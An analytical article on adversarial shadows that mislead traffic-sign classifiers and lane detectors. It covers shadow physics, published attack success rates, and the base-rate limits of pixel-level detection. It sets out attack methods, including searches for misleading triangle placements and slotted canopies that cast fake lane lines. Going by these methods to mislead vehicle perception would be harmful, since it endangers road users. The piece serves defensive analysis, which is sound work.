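# Why pixel-level checks struggle to tell adversarial shadows from ordinary ones

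## Shadows in images and what makes one adversarial

A shadow is a region of a surface that receives less light than its surroundings because an object blocks the light. Shadows change the brightness a camera records without changing the scene. They make object detection, tracking and semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel by what it belongs to) harder, according to *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also showed that a person could deliberately shade a traffic sign, using little more than a piece of cardboard and the Sun, so that an image classifier mistook it for a different sign. A passer-by may take such a shadow for the shade of a tree.

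An *adversarial shadow* is a shadow that someone chose because it makes a vision model err. An *incidental shadow*, such as that of a branch or a lamp post, is one that nobody chose for its effect on a model. It may still cause an error. A *pixel-level check* is a test that uses only image values: brightness, colour, edges, and frequencies (how rapidly the values vary across the image). It does not use the vision model or the geometry of the scene.

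### How a shadow forms

The light that a camera receives from a point on a surface depends on how much light arrives there and on what share of it the surface sends back. Guo and colleagues write this as a product, which they take from the Retinex theory of colour vision:

image value = illumination × reflectance

In a shadow, the object in the way (the occluder) removes part of the illumination, and the reflectance stays as it was. The product gains one more factor, A, which lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from pixel to pixel:

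image value in shadow = A × illumination × reflectance

If the white part of a sign reflects 80% of the light that reaches it, and a shadow cuts that light to 15% of its full-sun level, the camera receives 0.12 units of light instead of 0.80. A dark grey surface that reflects 12% of the light would send back the same amount in full sun, so a single value isn't enough to tell whether the paint is dark or the light is weak. Multiplying reflectance by illumination gives the amount of light, but it matches pixel values only roughly because ordinary image files store light values in compressed form. Outdoors, the fraction of light left in a shadow rarely comes near zero, because the sky and nearby surfaces still light the shaded region.

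Shadows in sunlight have soft edges because the Sun is a disc, not a point. The occluder hides the whole Sun in the umbra, or full shadow, but only part of it in the penumbra, the surrounding band where brightness rises gradually towards the lit side. The Sun spans about half a degree of the sky, so the penumbra widens by roughly a centimetre for every metre between the occluder and the surface. Cardboard one metre from a sign therefore casts a shadow with a fairly crisp edge, while a branch ten metres away casts a blurred one.

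Shadows get longer as the Sun gets lower. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), a study of attacks on lane-keeping systems, gives the example of a 5 m canopy that sticks out from a building at a height of 10 m. Its shadow is about 15 m long when the Sun is 45° above the horizon and about 62 m long at 10°. Someone can therefore shade a road or a sign from neighbouring land.

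*Physics-Grounded Attached Shadow Detection Using Approximate 3D Geometry and Light Direction* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates cast shadows, which fall on another surface, from attached shadows, which form where an object's own surface turns away from the light. It marks a surface as likely to be in attached shadow if the dot product of the light's direction of travel and the direction the surface faces is positive, which means the surface faces away from the light. Attached shadows are often fragmented because they follow the fine shape of the object, while cast shadows typically form continuous regions that trace the outline of the object blocking the light. A traffic sign is flat, so either its whole face turns away from the Sun or none of it does. Shade on only part of a sign is therefore a cast shadow, which is the kind an attacker uses.

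### Lightness and the darkness coefficient

Work on adversarial shadows mostly measures darkness in CIELAB, a colour scale that separates lightness (L) from two colour components, a (green to red) and b (blue to yellow). Lightness runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, in steps that roughly match what people see as equal steps. The definition from the International Commission on Illumination, CIE (2020), is, for all but the darkest colours,

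L* = 116 × (Y/Yn)^(1/3) − 16

where Y is the luminance of the surface (the amount of light, weighted by the eye's sensitivity) and Yn is the luminance of a reference white. Because of the cube root, lightness falls much more slowly than light does.

Zhong and colleagues simulate a shadow by multiplying the L value of every pixel in the shaded region by a constant k, the darkness coefficient, and leaving a and b unchanged. At k = 1 there is no shadow, and a lower k gives a darker shadow.

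To test whether real shadows behave this way, they compared pixel values in the shaded and lit areas of 400 images from SBU, a set of about 4,100 photographs for training shadow detectors. The mean ratio of shaded to lit values was 0.43 for L, 0.99 for A and 0.90 for B, and the two colour ratios varied little between images (standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07). They took this as support for the assumption that a shadow changes lightness and leaves colour nearly untouched.

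The 0.43 figure is useful but approximate. Hu and colleagues point out that SBU only occasionally labels attached shadows, so the figure mostly describes cast shadows, which makes it suitable for traffic signs. But the ratio compares different parts of a photograph, so a dark road next to a pale wall can lower it without any difference in lighting. The coefficient also varies widely around that average, depending on the light source, the layout of the scene, the material and the camera, which is why Zhong and colleagues ran their experiments at values from 0.20 to 0.70.

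I would trust the colour ratios less, if only because of how software stores colour.

OpenCV's *Color conversions* page says that the image-processing library adds 128 to a and b before storing them in 8-bit images. If the a value of a reddish surface halves from 20 to 10, the stored value falls only from 148 to 138, a ratio of 0.93. Zhong and colleagues do not state which scale they used, but elsewhere they apply a lightness cut-off of 120, which makes sense only on the 8-bit scale of 0 to 255. If they also computed the colour ratios on that scale, the ratios would be near 1 even where a shadow had removed much of the colour. The 0.43 is unaffected because OpenCV stores L without an offset.

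A coefficient of 0.43 sounds milder than it is. Take a pale surface with a lightness of 80. In the shadow its lightness is 0.43 × 80 = 34.4. To get back to light, solve the CIELAB equation for luminance:

Y/Yn = ((L* + 16) / 116)³

A lightness of 80 corresponds to 0.567 of the reference white, and a lightness of 34.4 to 0.082. Dividing 0.082 by 0.567 gives about 0.145, so the surface reflects about 14% as much light in shadow as it did before.

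The same k can represent different losses of light on different surfaces. A coefficient of 0.43 leaves about 18% of the light on a surface of lightness 50, compared with 14% on the pale surface. A physical shadow that cut the light on both surfaces to 14% would give k = 0.43 on the pale surface and about 0.37 on the darker one, so a single k for a whole sign is an approximation.

### What the classifier does and what the attacker changes

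A traffic-sign classifier receives a picture of one sign, usually cropped from a larger camera image, and returns a confidence score for every type of sign in its list. The type with the highest score is its answer. Most of the research tests classifiers on two image sets, LISA, which has 47 classes of US signs, and GTSRB, which has 43 classes of German signs. Zhong and colleagues kept only the 16 LISA classes with the most images. Some photographs in both sets were very dark or already in shadow, so they also removed every image in which the sign's mean lightness was below 120 out of 255 (about 47 on the 0-to-100 scale), which meant their attacks started from fairly well-lit signs.

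*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still uses GTSRB and a 16-class subset of LISA, and still creates shadows by lowering L inside a polygon.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer, ideally without a person noticing anything unusual. Many attacks on digital images change each pixel only very slightly. A shadow at k = 0.43 removes more than half of the lightness across a whole region. This change is visible, but it escapes attention because people are used to seeing shadows on things.

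The attacker mainly controls where the shadow falls. Zhong and colleagues use a triangular shadow, and their program searches for positions of its three corners that lower the classifier's confidence in the true sign until some other sign scores higher. The program needs the classifier's scores but no knowledge of its inner workings. The conditions on site determine how dark the shadow is, so before an attack the researchers cast an arbitrary shadow on the sign and measure k from it. An adversarial shadow made this way should be about as dark as any other shadow on the same sign in the same light.

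### Chosen or not, harmful or not

Whether someone chose a shadow and whether it causes an error are separate questions. A *harmful shadow* is any shadow, adversarial or incidental, that changes the model's output from right to wrong. Combining the two questions gives four cases.

| | The model's answer becomes wrong | The model's answer stays right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Someone chose the shadow for its effect** | Cardboard shades a "speed limit 25" sign, and the classifier answers "speed limit 35" | The Sun has moved, and the shadow of the same cardboard no longer misleads the classifier |
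| **Nobody chose it for its effect** | A lane detector takes the shadow of a fence for a lane line | A tree shades a sign, and the classifier still reads it correctly |

The speed-limit example comes from an outdoor test by Zhong and colleagues. They moved a camera towards the shaded sign, and the classifier labelled it "speed limit 35" in about 96% of the 220 frames. A car that acted on this label would drive 10 miles per hour over the limit. But the test didn't use a car, and the researchers drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame.

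They also simulated what happens as the Sun moves. For a German "speed limit 30" sign, they fixed the cardboard where its shadow would mislead the classifier at 8:30 a.m. The classifier classified the sign correctly until 8:28:07, as "speed limit 80" for the next two minutes, as "speed limit 20" until 8:30:52, and correctly again after that. The shadow misled the classifier for less than three of the ten simulated minutes, but it was adversarial throughout because the cardboard was there to cause the error.

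The best figures for errors without an attacker come from lane detection. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to render roads with the shadows of fences, railings, wires and streetlights. Seven lane detectors lost between 4.95 and 9.58 percentage points of accuracy, with an average loss of 7.20. Accuracy here means the share of lane points that the model places within 20 pixels of their true position. The researchers picked these shadows because such shadows can resemble lane markings, so the scenes lean towards difficult cases, but they did not search for the shadow that would hurt a particular model most, as an attacker would. The harm also depended on the kind of model. In driving systems that combine images with language, shadows did the least damage of the benchmark's four kinds of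 disturbance.

The railings show why it is hard to recognise an attack by its appearance. Sunlight passing between the rails casts bright lines on the road that, as Zhang and colleagues note, closely resemble lane markings. The attack in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* produces such lines on purpose, using a canopy with two slots that let sunlight through to form two bright stripes inside a larger shadow. A railing and a slotted canopy can leave similar light on the road, but they differ in who put them there and why.

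Such errors matter because a car steers and sets its speed based on what its software perceives. In a real-world test of the canopy attack, a car using a Comma 3X driver-assistance device left its lane and hit a barrier. Incidental disturbances can have similar results. When Zhang and colleagues connected their simulated scenes of shadows, reflections and road damage to complete driving systems, the systems made wrong decisions that led to accidents. A supervising driver should step in but may see no reason to. In the canopy study, 83.6% of participants failed to notice the pattern during simulated driving.

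### Three ways to respond

A check can flag the image so that the vehicle gives the reading less weight or looks for other evidence. Software can also correct the image before classification, either by shadow removal, which estimates how the shaded region would look in full light, or by purification, which alters the input to destroy a possible perturbation. Engineers can also change the classifier, typically by retraining it with shaded signs, so that shadows affect its output less. Correction and retraining can help even when no one knows whether a person chose the shadow, but a check meant to catch attacks has to determine this from the image.

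## What a check can decide from a single image

A check can only detect differences between an attacker's shadows and ordinary ones, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden will keep those differences small. Basic probability limits how well any check can do against such an attacker. The argument below is a derivation from first principles, not a published result about shadows, because no published study appears to have tested a check on adversarial and incidental shadows matched for darkness, size and position.

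### An attacker who uses only natural shadows

For one traffic sign and one classifier, let p be the distribution of ordinary shadows on the sign, meaning how likely each shaded image is when nobody interferes. Let F be the set of shadows that make the classifier fail, and let π be the probability that an ordinary shadow falls in F. If trees and lamp posts cast 1,000 equally likely shadows on the sign, and 10 of them mislead the classifier, π is 1%.

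A careful attacker uses only shadows that could have occurred naturally, and chooses among the harmful ones in proportion to how often they occur. The attacker's images then follow the distribution

q(x) = p(x) / π if x is in F, and 0 otherwise

In the example, the attacker picks one of the ten harmful shadows at random. To judge an image, compare how likely it is under an attack with how likely it is without one:

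q(x) / p(x) = 1/π inside F, and 0 outside F

The attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing each of the ten harmful shadows, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring naturally, so its likelihood ratio is 100. The ratio is 0 for the other 990 shadows, because this attacker only uses shadows that make the classifier wrong.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more attacks at a given false alarm rate than one that flags the images with the highest likelihood ratio. Here that test flags every image in F, so it catches every attack and has a false alarm rate of π. An engineer can reduce false alarms only by letting some images in F through, and halving the false alarms also halves the share of attacks caught. Nothing else about the image, such as the colour of the shadow or the softness of its edge, helps to decide which ones to let through.

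The best test therefore depends on the classifier. Different classifiers fail on different shadows, so the same photograph can be strong evidence of an attack on one car's software and no evidence of an attack on another's.

No pixel-level check can tell an attack from an ordinary shadow inside F. If a branch shades the sign exactly where the cardboard would have, the camera records the same pixels, and a check that uses only those pixels must give the same answer for both.

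Among attackers who always fool the classifier, the careful attacker is the hardest to catch. A check that flags a random half of the images in F has a false alarm rate of π/2 and catches half of all attacks, however the attacker chooses within F. No check with that false alarm rate does better against the careful attacker. If an attacker chooses within F in any other way, a sufficiently well-informed check can catch more than half of the attacks at the same false alarm rate.

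Safety engineers already use the formula for q. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer call it the failure distribution in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). They start with the probabilities of everything that could happen to an autonomous system, keep only those of the failures, and divide them by the total probability of failure. Sampling from this distribution would be the most efficient way to estimate how often a system fails. But engineers cannot construct it in practice, partly because the formula contains the failure probability they are trying to find (*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2020).

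An attacker can get around that problem by drawing ordinary shadows from a simulator, trying each one on a copy of the classifier and keeping the first that fools it. This produces exactly q without any knowledge of π, and takes 100 attempts on average when π = 1%. The directed search by Zhong and colleagues needed a similar number of queries when it succeeded, averaging 91 on LISA and 127 on GTSRB at k = 0.43. If only one ordinary shadow in a billion were harmful, random draws would take far too long, so the attacker would have to search more deliberately and might end up with a shadow that looks less ordinary.

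### What a pixel feature adds

A pixel-level check does not consult the classifier, so it cannot test for F directly. It has to rely on some feature T of the image, such as the darkness of the shadow or the sharpness of its edge. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio for a feature value t is

P(T = t | attack) / P(T = t | ordinary shadow) = P(F | T = t) / π

The right-hand side compares the rate at which ordinary shadows with that feature value mislead the classifier to the rate for all ordinary shadows. A feature is therefore useful only to the extent that it predicts the classifier's failure.

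Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 ordinary shadows and 2 of the 10 harmful ones are very dark. The proportion is 20% in both groups, so darkness does not help tell them apart. The same is true of any feature that is independent of F under p. If instead 5 of the 10 harmful shadows are very dark, the proportion is 50% for harmful shadows and 20% for ordinary ones, a ratio of 2.5. Seeing a very dark shadow would then raise the odds of an attack from one in a million to 2.5 in a million.

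An adaptive attacker can remove even this small advantage. An attacker who knows that the check measures darkness can pick one of the five very dark harmful shadows 20% of the time and one of the five lighter ones 80% of the time. Attacks are then very dark exactly as often as ordinary shadows are. This works as long as F contains shadows at every common level of darkness. That seems realistic, because Zhong and colleagues found a misleading triangle for 73% of the LISA images and 67% of the GTSRB images even with a weak shadow (k = 0.70).

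A check that combines many features is harder to evade this way, because the attacker has to match all of them together. But if the attacker draws from p restricted to F, the check can detect the attack only to the extent that its features predict failure. The practical value of brightness, colour, edge and frequency cues therefore depends on how well they predict a particular classifier's errors.

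### Why a test for F is hard to build

A perfect test for F would detect every shaded image on which the classifier's answer has become wrong. To do this, it would need information about the sign that the classifier lacks or doesn't use.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) makes this connection precise for small changes to an image. Suppose a detector either rejects an altered image or labels it correctly, for every alteration up to some size ε. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never rejects and is correct for every alteration up to ε/2. When the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives that image. The search always succeeds because it includes the original image, which the detector accepts. Every image in the search lies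 within ε of the original, so the label is correct.

The search would take far too long to run, but the result is useful for judging claims about detectors because the search needs no extra training data. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than any that existed. Results for one detector on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, implied a classifier that was right on 75% of attacked images, compared with 30% for the best real classifier. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the researchers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, not adaptive ones.

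The theorem as stated doesn't cover shadows. It requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjoining pixels it changes, violates this inequality. Triangular shadows raise a similar difficulty, since two of them can produce a pattern that no single triangle could. Still, anyone who claims to detect harmful shadows reliably should explain why the same information could not correct the classifier.

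Limited computing power may make detection even harder. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Gluch et al.) studies *transferable attacks*, in which an efficient program generates inputs that fool every efficient defender and that none of them can tell from ordinary data. A likelihood ratio of 1/π then exists in theory, but the defender cannot compute which images belong to F. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that every learnable classification task admits either such an attack or a defence when there is a quadratic gap in computing resources between attacker and defender. Neither result establishes whether the attack or the defence applies to shaded traffic signs.

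*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) claims guaranteed detection, which seems to contradict all this. Its method compares an image's neighbours in two spaces. One is the classifier's feature space, where an adversarial change moves the image towards the wrong class. The method creates the other by rounding every pixel value up or down to a prime number according to a secret key, which tends to reduce the effect of small changes. A mismatch between the two sets of neighbours indicates an attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 95% accurate for 12 of 13 kinds of attack. When the attacker knew the method but not the key, it was still 84% to 90% accurate across three image sets.

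The proofs rest on assumptions about how the classifier behaves near each image, and the experiments did not include shadows. Kaul and colleagues tested the predicted gap between clean and attacked images on changes of 2 to 8 brightness levels out of 255, whereas a shadow at k = 0.43 darkens a pale grey pixel with a lightness of 80 by nearly 120. Accuracy was lowest, at 85.7%, for Gaussian blur, which distorts both spaces in similar ways. Kaul and colleagues expect weaker results for low-frequency changes in general, and a shadow is mostly a low-frequency change apart from its edge.

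Even if the detector worked perfectly on shadows, it would detect any shadow that misleads the classifier, whether or not it was an attack. It uses the classifier's features, so an ordinary shadow that pushed the image towards the wrong class would produce the same mismatch as an attack.

### The base rate

Attacks are presumably rare in practice, so an alarm is less likely to indicate one than the comparison so far suggests, because that comparison treated attacks and ordinary shadows as equally common.

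Suppose that one in every million shaded signs carries an attacker's shadow and that π is 1%. Both figures are illustrative. A million shaded signs then include one attack and 999,999 ordinary shadows, of which about 10,000 mislead the classifier. A perfect test for F flags the attack and all 10,000 of the others, so it is right about an attack once in about 10,000 alarms. In general, if a is the share of shaded signs that an attacker has shaded,

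P(attack | alarm) = a / (a + (1 − a) × π)

The table gives the approximate number of alarms per real attack for a perfect test for F.

| Share of shaded signs with an attack | π = 10% | π = 1% | π = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 2 | 1.1 |

An alarm is good evidence of an attack only when attacks are at least about as common as harmful ordinary shadows. That could be true at a particular junction after someone has found cardboard there, but it is hard to imagine for a whole road network. The table also shows that if retraining the classifier cut π from 1% to 0.1%, each remaining alarm would be about ten times stronger evidence of an attack.

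Intrusion detection in computer networks has the same problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of an intrusion detector, because genuine intrusions are so rare among the events it examines. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that people in the field still had no clear idea how low a "low" false alarm rate needs to be. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) gives the same warning to engineers who use images to look for damage in structures.

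Published detectors of adversarial images raise far too many false alarms to be reliable when attacks are rare. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023) reports a single-image detector that, at its chosen threshold, caught 80% of physically attacked traffic signs and flagged 19% of clean ones. If those rates held for shaded signs and one in a million carried an attack, only one alarm in about 240,000 would be right. *PASA* (2024) compares detectors at thresholds meant to give false alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and warns that a detector is unlikely to keep its chosen rate on new images. At 1%, even a detector that missed no attacks would raise about 10,000 false alarms per million images. With one attack per million images, its false alarm rate would have to be about one in a million for half of its alarms to be right.

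Summary scores can hide this problem. Many researchers report the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Against the careful attacker, a perfect test for F scores 1 − π/2, or 0.995 when π is 1%. That looks like the score of an almost perfect attack detector, but only one in 10,000 of the test's alarms is correct.

### When attackers depart from ordinary shadows

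The argument assumes an attacker who matches p exactly, and real attackers may not. They may put a shadow where nothing nearby could cast one, use cardboard so close to the sign that the shadow's edge is unusually sharp, or light the sign with a lamp at night, as Zhong and colleagues did with a flashlight in a dark stairwell. An image that is common among attacks but very rare under p has a likelihood ratio far above 1/π, and a check may be able to detect it without using the classifier.

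*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack unnatural enough to detect by counting shapes. The attack adds many extra shapes and edges to a traffic sign, and the defence flags an image that contains too many shapes. The counts for clean and attacked images overlapped only slightly in tests on 54 clean and 400 attacked images from static scenes, and 476 clean and 1,158 attacked images from a moving vehicle. The researchers chose the threshold using images from these same experiments, so the separation could be worse elsewhere. The rule would also transfer badly to shadows. A triangular shadow cast by a piece of cardboard adds few shapes, while sunlight through leaves can add dozens, so the defence could miss the attack and flag the ordinary shadows.

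Shadow attackers have reason to stay close to p, and doing so lowers their success rate only a little. Zhong and colleagues limited themselves to triangles partly because polygons with more corners look unnatural. Using nine corners instead of three would have raised their success rate only from 97.95% to 99.59% on LISA, and from 90.80% to 97.59% on GTSRB. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) extends their attack to Street View images, again with shadows meant to look as if a tree or building had cast them. It is unknown how closely either set of simulated shadows matches the distribution of real shadows on traffic signs.

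The way an adversarial shadow is chosen may help a check detect it. For outdoor use, Zhong and colleagues look for a triangle that misleads the classifier on average over the original image and ten copies with altered brightness, perspective, blur and k. This favours shadows that cause errors under many conditions, whereas some ordinary harmful shadows presumably cause them only at a certain distance or exposure. A check with access to the classifier could alter the image slightly and test whether the answer changes. That would help only if ordinary harmful shadows are more fragile, which would need to be measured.

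Some changes are too small for any test to detect. In *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples*, Smirnov (2024) analyses an adversary who sees a sample of normally distributed numbers and then shifts some of them by a fixed amount. Smirnov derives exact thresholds, based on the size and number of the shifts, at which detection becomes impossible. The thresholds don't carry over to photographs, but someone placing cardboard to cast a shadow has the same advantage as this adversary, because both can see the natural variation before deciding what to change.

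Attacks sometimes fail, for example when wind moves the cardboard, but this hardly affects the base-rate problem. If 10% of attacks leave the classifier's answer right and π is 1%, the likelihood ratio falls from 100 to 90 inside F and rises from 0 to about 0.1 outside it (assuming the failed attacks look like ordinary harmless shadows).

### Harm or intent

Whether 10,000 alarms per attack is a failure depends on what the alarms are for. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that changes the classifier's answer but not a human annotator's, and that looks sufficiently similar to the original to the human. The definition doesn't depend on who made the change, or whether anyone did, so a branch's shadow could meet it as easily as a shadow from cardboard.

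A car that reads "speed limit 25" as "speed limit 35" is in the same danger whether a branch or an attacker shaded the sign, and it should respond in the same way. A perfect test for F would make no mistakes in this role, because each of its 10,000 alarms about ordinary shadows would be a real misreading that the car needed to catch. Imperfect tests also flag harmless shadows, so their number of false alarms per hour of driving matters.

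Intent matters to a road authority looking for tampering and to a crash investigator. But when only one alarm in 10,000 comes from an attack, an alarm can't justify an accusation, and nearly every trip to look for an attacker would be wasted. It would be more accurate to report that a shadow at this place and time makes the classifier misread the sign. That report can be correct whatever cast the shadow, and a crew that visits the sign may find something it can fix, such as a piece of cardboard to remove or a branch to cut.

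Proof of intent has to come from outside the image. Cardboard fixed to a neighbouring fence would be strong evidence. A shadow that returns at the same hour each day would not be enough, because a tree's shadow does that too. The attacker's preparation may also leave records. *AdvQDet* (2024) describes a way to detect attackers who send a model many similar images while searching for one that works, since ordinary users' images vary much more. This could reveal the roughly 100 queries that a shadow search needs, but only if the attacker sends them to a monitored system rather than a private copy of the classifier.

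## Which shadows make classifiers fail, with and without an attacker

An attack's success rate is the share of signs for which a search finds at least one shadow that fools the classifier. The share of ordinary shadows that fool it, called π above, can be tiny even when the success rate is close to 100%. Researchers have repeatedly measured success rates but rarely π, so most of the evidence on ordinary shadows comes from studies with other aims.

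### Triangles on single images

Zhong and colleagues introduced the attack in 2022 and tested it on two small convolutional networks, one for LISA and one for GTSRB. Without added shadows, the networks classified 99.63% and 99.00% of the test signs correctly. For each test image, the researchers fixed k and searched for a misleading triangle using particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a group of candidate triangles and moves them towards the best found so far. If no triangle worked, they restarted the search up to four times. The search needs only the classifier's scores, so keeping a network's weights secret does not prevent the attack.

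The table gives the share of signs misread at several values of k, and the average number of queries in the searches that succeeded.

| k | LISA, misread | GTSRB, misread | LISA, queries | GTSRB, queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 100.00% | 97.37% | 27 | 98 |
| 0.30 | 99.73% | 95.14% | 38 | 113 |
| 0.43 | 98.23% | 90.47% | 91 | 127 |
| 0.50 | 96.04% | 87.15% | 137 | 156 |
| 0.60 | 88.81% | 80.36% | 196 | 232 |
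| 0.70 | 72.71% | 66.73% | 293 | 343 |

Darker shadows work better, but an attack does not need a particularly dark one. Raising k from 0.43 to 0.50 lowers the success rate by only two or three percentage points. At k = 0.70, a pale surface with a lightness of 80 reflects about 42% as much light as it would in full sun, and the attack still works on roughly seven signs in ten.

Increasing the number of starts from five to 100 raised the success rate to 99.18% on LISA and 93.22% on GTSRB. For the remaining German signs, about one in 15, harmful triangles either do not exist or are too rare for this search to find.

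The attack also works on video. In the outdoor test, the classifier misclassified the sign in every frame. Indoors, the researchers lit four US speed-limit signs with a flashlight and filmed 100 frames of each. The classifier was wrong in 95% to 100% of the frames, and it produced the same wrong label in 71% to 93% of them. For three of the signs, that label was another speed limit. The fourth, "speed limit 45", was mostly classified as "signal ahead".

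The attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the classifier gives. Zhong and colleagues suspect that shadows can change an image in too few ways to allow this, so their program accepts the first error it finds and then runs a second search to make that error more stable. The attack also needs one strong light source. In dull light, or when several lamps light the sign, the shadow is faint and the attack succeeds less often.

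Later work relies heavily on this set-up. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* uses the same kind of search against a LISA network, and Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022) tested a defence against the same attack in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*. Much of what is known about shaded signs therefore comes from small networks and one way of drawing a shadow.

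### A shadow that works for a whole approach

A car photographs a sign many times as it approaches, so a shadow that fools one frame may do little harm. In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) looked for shadows that mislead a classifier throughout an approach. They used GTSRB, which has 1,306 sequences, each with 30 frames of one sign at changing distances. They attacked the 15% of sequences (about 196) kept out of training. Without shadows, their classifier was 97.3% accurate.

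All 30 frames had to use the same shape, either a triangle or a quadrilateral, and the same darkness, with k between 0.3 and 0.9. A genetic algorithm chose the shape by keeping the better half of the candidates, recombining them, and making small random changes.

The search's second objective rewarded shadows that changed attention maps, which show how strongly a type of network called a vision transformer weighs each part of an image. The researchers took these maps from a separate transformer, not from the classifier under attack. The table gives the share of sequences in which the classifier misread at least the stated number of frames.

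| Misread frames out of 30 | Triangle, without maps | Triangle, with maps | Polygon, without maps | Polygon, with maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 or more | 65.7% | 84.2% | 70.4% | 87.5% |
| 27 or more | 50.6% | 64.2% | 55.1% | 68.3% |
| 29 or more | 40.4% | 52.3% | 45.5% | 56.9% |

When the search used attention maps, it succeeded on 52.3% to 87.5% of sequences, depending mostly on how many frames had to be misclassified to count as a success.

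The benefit of the maps is less certain than the table suggests. The algorithm printed by MohajerAnsari and colleagues keeps the candidates with the lowest loss, but its classification loss is lowest when the classifier is most confident in the *true* sign, so as written it would favour harmless shadows. If this is only a misprint, the gain of 11 to 19 percentage points stands. If the code has the same error, the search without maps was favouring harmless shadows, and almost any second objective might have improved on it.

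The researchers crop and resize every frame so that the sign fills it, and they also enlarge the shadow over the sequence, for instance from 60% to 100% of its full size. A real shadow would keep its size in the cropped frames, because it covers almost the same part of the sign for the few seconds that an approach takes. These tests were entirely digital, and nobody has reported how often a physical shadow would last for 29 frames out of 30.

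Whether 17 misread frames matter depends on how far the car is from the sign when they occur. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) calculate that a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 26 m to stop comfortably on dry asphalt and about 51 m on wet asphalt, assuming a one-second reaction time. If the software first reads a stop sign correctly from 20 m away, the car can't stop comfortably in time on either surface.

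### Light patches, obstructions and lane lines

Shadows are one of several ordinary-looking changes that can mislead a classifier. In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared digital shadows with bright patches and simulated obstructions on two sets of traffic signs, GTSRB and PTSD. The attacks had high success rates against both specialised traffic-sign networks and general-purpose ones. Networks with a *spatial transformer*, a component that learns to shift, rotate or rescale the image before classification, were the most robust, particularly to changes in lighting. This is a little surprising because the component corrects geometry, not brightness.

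In lane detection, the harmful part of the pattern can be the light inside the shadow. The canopy attack in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* relies on bright stripes, which the researchers describe by length, width, distance from the real line and angle to it. A genetic algorithm tests each candidate on three detectors at once. Half of the score depends on how much of the stripe the detectors mark as a lane line, and the other half on how many detectors make the mistake.

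All three detectors failed on long stripes that were about as wide as a painted line and nearly parallel to the lane. Such stripes mislead different detectors because they look like lane lines. The researchers blame shadow-removal steps that treat bright areas inside a shadow as unshaded road. Those steps may contribute, but a stripe with the right width, contrast and direction could mislead a detector without them.

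Higher contrast made the error appear sooner. On a miniature road 165 cm long, a driver-assistance device travelled about 64 cm before it first mistook a dim stripe (40 lux) for a lane boundary, but only about 10 cm when the stripe was bright (757 lux).

In simulation, however, detecting a single false line never caused a safety violation, because the system fell back on the real markings or the kerb. The attack needed two parallel stripes, so that the system treated them as the left and right edges of a lane. With stripes 35 m long, it succeeded in 93% of simulated runs on average.

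### Shadows that nobody chose

The simplest way to start estimating π would be to put random triangular shadows on the test signs and count the errors. Zhong and colleagues do not report this count, although they retrained their networks with random shadows.

The published average query counts can't establish what share of random triangular shadows would be harmful. Suppose a program drew triangles at random and needed 91 draws on average to find a harmful one. If all signs were equally easy to attack, about 1.1% of random triangles would be harmful. But if half of the signs took 2 draws on average and the other half took 180, the average would still be 91, and about 25% of random triangles would be harmful. The real program also improves its candidates as it goes, so random draws would presumably take longer, which would lower both estimates. The published averages are compatible with a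 share well below 1% and with one of 25% or more.

The simulation of the moving Sun gives a rough idea of how precisely a shadow must be placed to fool a classifier. Zhong and colleagues simulated eight German speed-limit signs, and the errors on them lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. On the "speed limit 30" sign, they lasted 2 minutes and 45 seconds. If the simulated date was near an equinox, the shadow would have moved across that sign at about 1.7 cm per minute, so the classifier would have been wrong over less than 5 cm of movement. This suggests that harmful positions form small regions. The simulation doesn't show how many such regions a sign has, and the researchers chose a path that led through one.

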